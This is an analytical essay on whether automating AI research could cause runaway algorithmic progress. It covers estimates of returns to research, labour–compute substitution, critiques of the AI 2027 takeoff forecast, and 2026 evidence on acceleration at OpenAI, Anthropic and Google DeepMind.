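The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. The returns to research, r, express this as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers do the work. The time it takes is therefore

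2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times that of the last one. At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, and at r = 3 each takes only 63% as long. The two examples with papers correspond to an r of 0.63 and 1.7.

Even slowing progress can be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Runaway progress can't last forever, because r must fall to zero as algorithms approach the physical limits of what the chips can do, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

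### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. Tadepalli relied mainly on the falling cost of running AI models, since this determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, and combined it with three estimates for training. This gave an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. Staff at leading developers grew about 2.4 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

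The table adds Forethought's figure for image recognition and three other sources that Tadepalli lists: a 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues, a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill, and a 2025 analysis by Davidson and Houlden.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
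| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes 1. Forethought also cites estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles, and, very roughly, 4 for algorithms in general. The last estimate comes from comparing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

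Eth and Davidson put r at 1 to 4 overall. They raised it, perhaps by up to a factor of two each time, for techniques applied after training and for new capabilities that efficiency measurements miss. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed, because the compute past researchers had for experiments kept growing. Both adjustments are judgements and are as large as the differences between the measurements.

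All the uncertainty about *a* carries over to these estimates. With staff growing 2.4 times a year, an efficiency gain of 1.6 times a year gives an r of about 0.5, a gain of 3 times gives 1.3, and a gain of 10 times gives 2.7. Researchers have proposed all three rates for language models. If past gains depended on training runs getting larger, r on fixed hardware is lower than these figures.

Another weakness is that the research input counts only people, even though developers' stocks of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If chips count for half of research input, Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.90. The headcounts also include product and sales staff, whose numbers may have grown faster or slower than those of researchers.

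### From Davidson's 2023 model to AI 2027

Davidson included this loop in his 2023 forecast, the compute-centric successor to Cotra's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) write in *Takeoff Forecast* that the main model was not designed to predict what happens once AI systems do all AI research. A separate section gave a 65% chance that software progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If it did, the median gain would be 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 at the time, and he later lowered it to 1.2. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, compared with 71% when r is 2.

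*Takeoff Forecast* is the part of the AI 2027 scenario that covers what happens after AI systems become better than any human at coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI systems reach this point in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. They estimated how many years human researchers would need to reach each further milestone without AI help and how much AI systems would speed up the work, then combined these estimates in a simulation.

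| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

In the median case, AI systems do about 118 years of human research in 13 months. However, the 80% interval for the last step is 2.4 to 1,000,000 human years, and the interval for the final date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

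The multipliers come from surveys and guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superhuman coders to write code about 100 times faster, but most of that gain disappears because experiments still take time to run. They multiplied several smaller effects, such as using all the chips for the most promising project (1.5 to 3 times) and catching bugs before they waste compute (1.2 to 2 times). The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

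A superhuman AI researcher, as they define it, matches the best human researcher, works 30 times faster and exists in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for such a researcher, but they found that too high and relied on two survey-based estimates of 24 and 26. The figure of 250 draws on answers from eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their answers implied that a company is 3.25 times as productive with the best researchers' judgement about experiments as with the median researcher's. Two more steps of that size multiply the speed-up by about 10, which gives the 250.

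Their forecast also implies an r of about 4. They assumed that ten years of human research lead to an AI system as good as a median researcher, and that five more years lead to a superhuman system that makes progress about five times as fast. Output therefore doubles 2.3 times while cumulative research grows from 10 to 15 years, or 0.6 doublings. If the second step took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3 and the next milestone would take 60 human years instead of 19.

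They defend a high r on the grounds that efficiency studies measure how little compute new algorithms need to match old results. It would be at least as relevant to measure how much compute the old algorithms would need to match new results, and for some abilities no amount might be enough. This is a good reason to think that the measured values are too low, but it doesn't show that 4 is right. In December 2025 they published a revised model and added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

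### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a detailed critique of these multipliers, argues that a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and evaluating safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. In the comments, the critic gave an example with 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI doesn't speed up ten of them, at least 1% of the work continues at its old pace, so the whole process can become at most 100 times faster.

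Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, arguing that even if people spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed that up at all, AI can still more than double the rate of progress by choosing much better experiments. The critic answered that progress isn't simply the product of experiment choice and implementation speed, and that AI systems will probably learn to implement experiments before they learn to choose them well.

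A commenter called Ryan replied more effectively that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at everything that would otherwise hold research back, and also works 30 times faster. In the critic's example, even the ten difficult activities would then take a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Ryan concluded that the critic really disagreed about how long it would take to build such a system. The critic largely accepted this and admitted misunderstanding the milestones.

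This reply works for the later milestones only by moving the difficulty to the step before them. For some time, AI systems may be so bad at certain tasks that extra speed and copies don't help. Tadepalli makes a similar point about models that treat all research labour as interchangeable. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

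In Tadepalli's own model, runaway progress therefore requires the cost of running AI systems to fall fast enough and the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. To estimate how fast that share shrinks, Tadepalli used the length of tasks that AI systems complete with 50% success. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths to the 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

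On this measure, the returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. When they don't both hold, the usual cause is slow efficiency gains. This is only weak evidence against the critic's view of the main obstacle, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and the critic had warned against judging automation by tasks that are easy to test.

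Cunningham and colleagues asked how much a better model helps research, measuring capability in points on Epoch AI's index. Assuming an r of 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. A self-reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic, spread over 16 points of progress, amounts to at most 9% per point, which is below that threshold. But if r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%. The conclusion therefore depends on r, which is poorly measured, and on a productivity figure that the researchers think is very likely too high.

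### Experiments and training time

Ryan accepted that a shortage of compute could matter a great deal even if AI systems can do every task. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much compute for each subjective hour of work.

To estimate how much limited compute slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast their own work would go with more or less of it. The median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times as much compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth as much. The tenfold cut slows research more than the tenfold increase speeds it up, as one would expect if labour can only partly replace compute.

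A CES formula that fits both answers has an elasticity of about 0.6 and implies that unlimited labour on the same chips would speed up research at most 38-fold. That is enough for the multiplier of 25, but reaching 250 or 2,000 would also require AI systems to learn much more than people do from each experiment.

This ceiling depends heavily on the survey answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because frontier research uses more compute than safety research. With only that change, the ceiling falls to about 6. If the 1.18 also rises to 2, the upper end of the median answer in a larger Twitter poll, the ceiling becomes nearly 300. The survey therefore provides very little information about how far labour could make up for limited compute.

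Forethought gives several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers may not always need large experiments. AI systems doing research could check every design for errors, stop failed experiments early, and work more on methods that need little compute, such as improving the software around existing models.

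These are plausible ways to get more out of each chip, but most look like one-off gains, because once an experiment wastes no compute, there is no more waste to remove. Predicting the loss of a larger model is also easier than predicting whether a new method will still help at that size. Runaway progress would require researchers to keep finding bigger savings, which is more likely if their judgement keeps improving than if they only remove waste.

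Training time is a separate limit, because a larger workforce can't by itself shorten a two-month run. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still have ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took two months and each later run were 20% shorter than the last, even an endless series of runs would take ten months in total.

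In the example, a third of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, goes to saving time, so closing a gap of 3 OOM takes about 4.4 OOM of algorithmic improvement. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems right as long as efficiency keeps improving quickly, but the delay also gives other limits more time to take effect.

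### Measuring how well labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what companies had bought. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher if the two can easily replace each other, but should have kept that ratio about the same if they need both in fixed proportions.

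One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages was associated with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee, an elasticity of substitution that makes labour and compute good substitutes. But when the study replaced compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's model, though this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without more experiments.

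The definition matters because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment of a given size costs half as much, but one near the frontier costs twice as much. Measured in FLOP, companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper, which looks like they were substituting it for labour. Measured in near-frontier experiments, they kept paying for compute as it became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labour.

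The second estimate has a serious flaw because its data on research compute come from one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This made the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which they acknowledge could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, which implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

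The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 for the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that labour and compute are complements.

That boundary decides what r has to be for runaway progress on fixed hardware:

- With an elasticity above 1, r must be above 1.
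- With an elasticity of exactly 1, research is the product of labour and compute, and r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. If the weights are equal, r must be above 2.
- With an elasticity below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress could run away only if even a fixed team of human researchers could make it do so, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whether the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is above or below one matters less for a forecast of the next decade than for the distant future. With an elasticity of 0.89 and equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling on research effort when computing power is fixed is about 300 times its starting level.

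The survey *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence on compute mixed. It concludes that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. The answer depends partly on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, an ability that Whitfill and Wu assume stays constant. If AI systems keep getting better at it, they can learn as much as before from ever smaller runs, and labour does replace compute.

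### What the answers do to the forecast date

Suppose AI systems take over AI research after 2.9 years, when 3 of the 6 OOM in the illustrative case remain, and governments then freeze the supply of chips. Better algorithms would have to close the rest of the gap, which is about ten doublings of efficiency. The table shows how long ten doublings take if the first takes a month, a pace that Forethought considers possible.

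In the last column, research is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Twice as many AI researchers then do only 1.4 times as much useful research, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last.

| r | Ten doublings if only labour matters | Ten doublings if labour and compute matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 57 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 6.2 years |
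| 1.2 | 6 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 5 months |

If labour can't replace compute at all, the takeover brings no initial boost. The first doubling takes the usual 8 months, and at r = 1.2 all ten doublings take about 270 years. Under a freeze, the date therefore depends on both r and the elasticity of substitution, and the elasticity can change it by centuries.

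The differences are much smaller if physical compute keeps growing by 0.6 OOM a year. Without any speed-up from AI, the last 3 OOM take another 2.9 years (5.7 years for the whole gap). They take 2 years if AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress (4.9 in total), about 1 year if it raises the rate fivefold (3.9 in total), and 3 months if it raises it 25-fold (3.1 in total). Even infinitely fast progress after the takeover could not close the whole gap in less than 2.9 years, so the forecast depends heavily on when AI systems take over the research.

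The later AI takes over AI research, the less time the feedback loop can save. If this happens when only one order of magnitude remains, even an explosion brings the date forward by less than a year. An AI system that can do all of AI research may already be close to transformative. In that case, the feedback loop would have little effect on when the first transformative system arrives, and would mainly affect how soon much more capable ones follow.

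## Whether progress sped up in 2026, and why

If AI systems are starting to take over AI research, progress should speed up well before they can do all of it. Forecasters got their first detailed evidence on this in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published pretraining losses for its models since 2022. Progress sped up at both companies by at least one measure. It is less clear whether algorithmic efficiency improved faster, and whether the cause of the speedup will last.

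### What one fast year does to a forecast

A forecaster who extends a steady trend has to decide whether to adopt the new rate or expect the old one to return. Suppose the combined rate in the illustrative case doubles from 1.05 to 2.1 OOM a year. If it returns to 1.05 after one year, the gap of 6 OOM closes in 4.7 years instead of 5.7. If it stays at 2.1, the gap closes in 2.9 years. The two cases are identical during the first year, so a forecaster can't distinguish them using the trend alone.

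A forecaster with a wide distribution over rates of progress may already have given the faster rate some probability, and can now raise that probability. But if each run of the model keeps a single baseline rate, as in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, no run contains a sudden change of pace. A forecaster who fits such a model to one fast year may wrongly conclude that the long-run rate was high all along.

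Under the several-processes view, the rate changes whenever one constraint loosens or another starts to limit progress, so a change is not surprising. Forecasters need to know which constraint changed to judge whether the speed-up will last. It should continue and probably grow if AI systems relieved a shortage of research labour, but if a company fixed a fault in its training methods, progress should slow again once the company has caught up.

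### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models (models before any later training stages) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that most AI techniques merely harness that intelligence. He therefore wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands.

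OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the token that actually came next a probability of 40%, compared with 47% at a loss of 0.76. An unreleased model had reached 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

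Two days later, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach that level in two and a half to four months at the new rate, compared with about a year and a half to nearly two and a half years at the old one.

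Part of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would cover more text and be harder to predict, so the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Without a correction, real progress in 2024 would look like stagnation, and the bend in 2026 would look sharper than it was.

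The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different worry. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other data. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though he thinks it possible.

### Why a falling loss isn't yet an efficiency gain

A lower loss can come from a better training method or more compute, and the loss alone doesn't show which. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP.

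A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose the loss starts at 0.9 and is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.05, the same made-up exponent as before. A fall of 0.156 in a year then requires 1.65 OOM more effective compute. Any split between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency could have produced that increase.

| Yearly growth in pretraining compute | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
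|---|---|
| 0.6 OOM (4 times) | 1.05 OOM (11 times) |
| 1.2 OOM (16 times) | 0.45 OOM (2.8 times) |
| 1.65 OOM (45 times) | None |

All three rows produce the same loss curve. In the top row, algorithmic progress is more than twice as fast as in the illustrative case. In the middle row, the rate of algorithmic progress is unchanged, and OpenAI has scaled up its training runs faster instead.

The total of 1.65 OOM is uncertain too. If 0.4 of the 0.9 is irreducible because some of the code is unpredictable, the same fall in loss would take about 3.3 OOM. "Seven times faster" describes only the loss on one set of code, so forecasters can't multiply *a* by seven.

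Outsiders could calculate the efficiency gain with Davidson's method if OpenAI also published each model's training compute and the scaling curve of an older method. Knowing which data each model trained on would also help. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

### A backlog at OpenAI

The slow progress in the years before 2026 is as odd as the fast progress in the months after. With the same made-up exponent, a fall of 0.022 a year requires only 0.2 OOM of effective compute, a third of what growth in notable models' physical compute alone would have contributed. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from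 later training stages and reasoning. Pretraining then started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this history explains most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, a model code-named Spud appeared, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used compute that it had been unable to exploit. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for a second large run.

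Two years of unused chips and research could plausibly account for the speedup. At the usual 1.05 OOM a year, they add up to 2.1 OOM, while nine months of the new slope require only about 1.2 OOM, assuming the made-up exponent and no irreducible loss. A line from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026 falls by about 0.05 a year, more than twice METR's slope for the slow years. The new slope is therefore about three times the average since GPT-4, and some of the factor of seven comes from comparing it with a period of little progress.

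gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. That seems fair. The account also makes a prediction, because a company can only use up a backlog once. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the backlog can't be the reason. Pachocki expects that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

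### Why capability scores didn't bend with the loss

Better base models should do better on benchmarks, so a sharp fall in loss should show up there too. Researchers at METR looked for this in two indices that combine many test results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) explained in November how METR's index is constructed. Neither index has a break in early 2026.

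In a note on 5 December, the METR researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between the perplexity of OpenAI's models and their results on capability measures (summarised by the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

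Suppose better prediction added 3 index points in 2025 and better use of long outputs added 13, and that these figures were reversed in 2026. The index would rise by 16 points in both years, but the loss curve would bend sharply. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR's notes go through less review than its reports.

There is good evidence that capability can rise without a fall in loss. Ben Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI points, the difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual 16.6 points a year. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.

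In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about Anthropic's models. On 4 December he published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki's. Large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved the models' ECI scores but left the loss almost unchanged. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, so algorithmic efficiency could keep improving while the loss stayed the same.

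According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's flat period fits gw's account of an unusual stall there. The two companies tested on different data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

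Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress the loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of the base model behind each one. He then fitted

ECI = p + q × loss + s × release date

where p, q and s are constants. The last one, s, is the yearly gain among models with equally good base models. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace remained with the loss held fixed (the interval is 35–75%).

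Ivanov got much the same result with losses on code, web text and a mixture of other data, which makes Ord's worry about code less serious, at least for open-weight models. He concluded that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result holds for the leading developers, but he isn't sure it does. Developers under a cap would put more effort into whatever it doesn't restrict, so progress under the cap could be faster than in his data.

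For forecasting transformative AI, a broad capability index is probably a better guide than the loss on one company's code, although models now do so well on many tests that the tests may no longer show a speed-up. Even so, OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that it made quick progress overall.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for a speed-up in overall progress comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of ECI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

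The public index data support the doubling itself, but the explanation for it rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

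If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in the Rosetta Stone study's formula, doubling the pace of capability growth requires doubling c + a. The table applies this to the illustrative case. It assumes that the new pace lasts and that physical compute kept growing by 0.6 OOM a year, so algorithms had to supply all of the increase.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic progress needed (OOM a year) | Compared with before | Years to close the gap |
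|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.77 | 1.7 times | 4.4 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 3.3 times | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 2.55 | 5.7 times | 1.9 |

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra now works at METR, but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If overall progress doubled, algorithmic progress must have been 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widened to 2 to 3 times to allow for other causes. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. They have also used up easy improvements faster, which raises the necessary gain to perhaps 10 times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

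The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's calculation depends heavily on how much weight labour is given. If labour counted for 70% of research input instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 would become 2.7 to 4.8, and at 30% it would become 10 to 39. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as Cunningham and colleagues suspected they had in an earlier, lower estimate.

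If METR is right about the cause, though, the result is evidence on whether labour can replace compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research output on a fixed stock of chips. A gain of 2.5 to 3 times from AI labour would rule out those values, unless AI systems also learn more from each experiment than people do.

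Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

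### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist doubts that AI help is needed to explain the doubling. The frontier of ECI had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Separating the companies shows that this speed-up happened at OpenAI, which then pulled ahead. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up in 2024, but they had one of about the same size in late 2025. So each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the two doublings did not compound to make the frontier four times as fast.

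Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break, which came a year later, couldn't also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the idea that training methods can change the rate of progress. The 2024 acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning, more compute spent on answering, and models that write out their reasoning. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures examined, but not on an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Progress there may have stayed linear because reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

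Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its own break, so the explanation works only if the company didn't scale up this type of training until later that year. But the comparison between companies is a real problem for the view that AI help caused the break. OpenAI's researchers also have very capable agents, yet neither capability index has a break in early 2026. Anthropic may have had better agents earlier or used them more, but the public evidence doesn't show this.

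According to Cotra, METR allows that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still this fast. Reinforcement learning could have started the speed-up, and AI help could be sustaining it. In that case, nostalgebraist and METR could both be right, and the forecast depends on how much of current progress comes from AI help.

More training compute could be another cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. If so, part of the jump came from spending more on training, and progress may slow again as compute returns to its trend. The analysis had no reliable compute figures for recent models, so this remains a guess.

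Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR had argued that there was more than just a jump. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. A lasting speed-up of that size would close the illustrative gap in about 3.5 years instead of 2.9, before counting the jump itself. The same few data points are therefore consistent with noticeably different long-run rates.

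### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment.

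This is useful evidence because AI was doing a large share of the company's coding and the company still found no break. Coding is only part of research, and if experiments or judgement limit progress, a company can automate most of its coding without much effect on *a*. But this may already have changed. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

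Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on tasks AI systems complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. From June to October, the task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than these forecasts imply.

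Naam's comparison doesn't contradict the doubling at Anthropic, which concerns the pace of progress on an index. But the comparison makes it riskier to infer from an index how much research AI systems can do. Ordinary research tasks are messier than test questions, and a model can improve quickly on test questions without improving as quickly on research tasks.

### A test for a forecast distribution

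The AI Futures Project had published probabilities for this kind of speed-up, so METR's estimate allows an unusually direct test of them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), the group inferred from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale roughly reproduces this figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

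Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026.

When an event happens that a model gave a 4% probability, that is a strong reason to prefer another model, though it doesn't prove the first one is bad. A forecaster who had equal confidence in this model and in a rival that gave the same event 40% would then favour the rival by ten to one. The test is weaker here because nobody observed the 1.7 directly. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of only 1.2 times.

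All of the group's forecasters came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. The group now uses this term for the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the group's new forecast. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

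They checked this with several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI systems' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's contribution to research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
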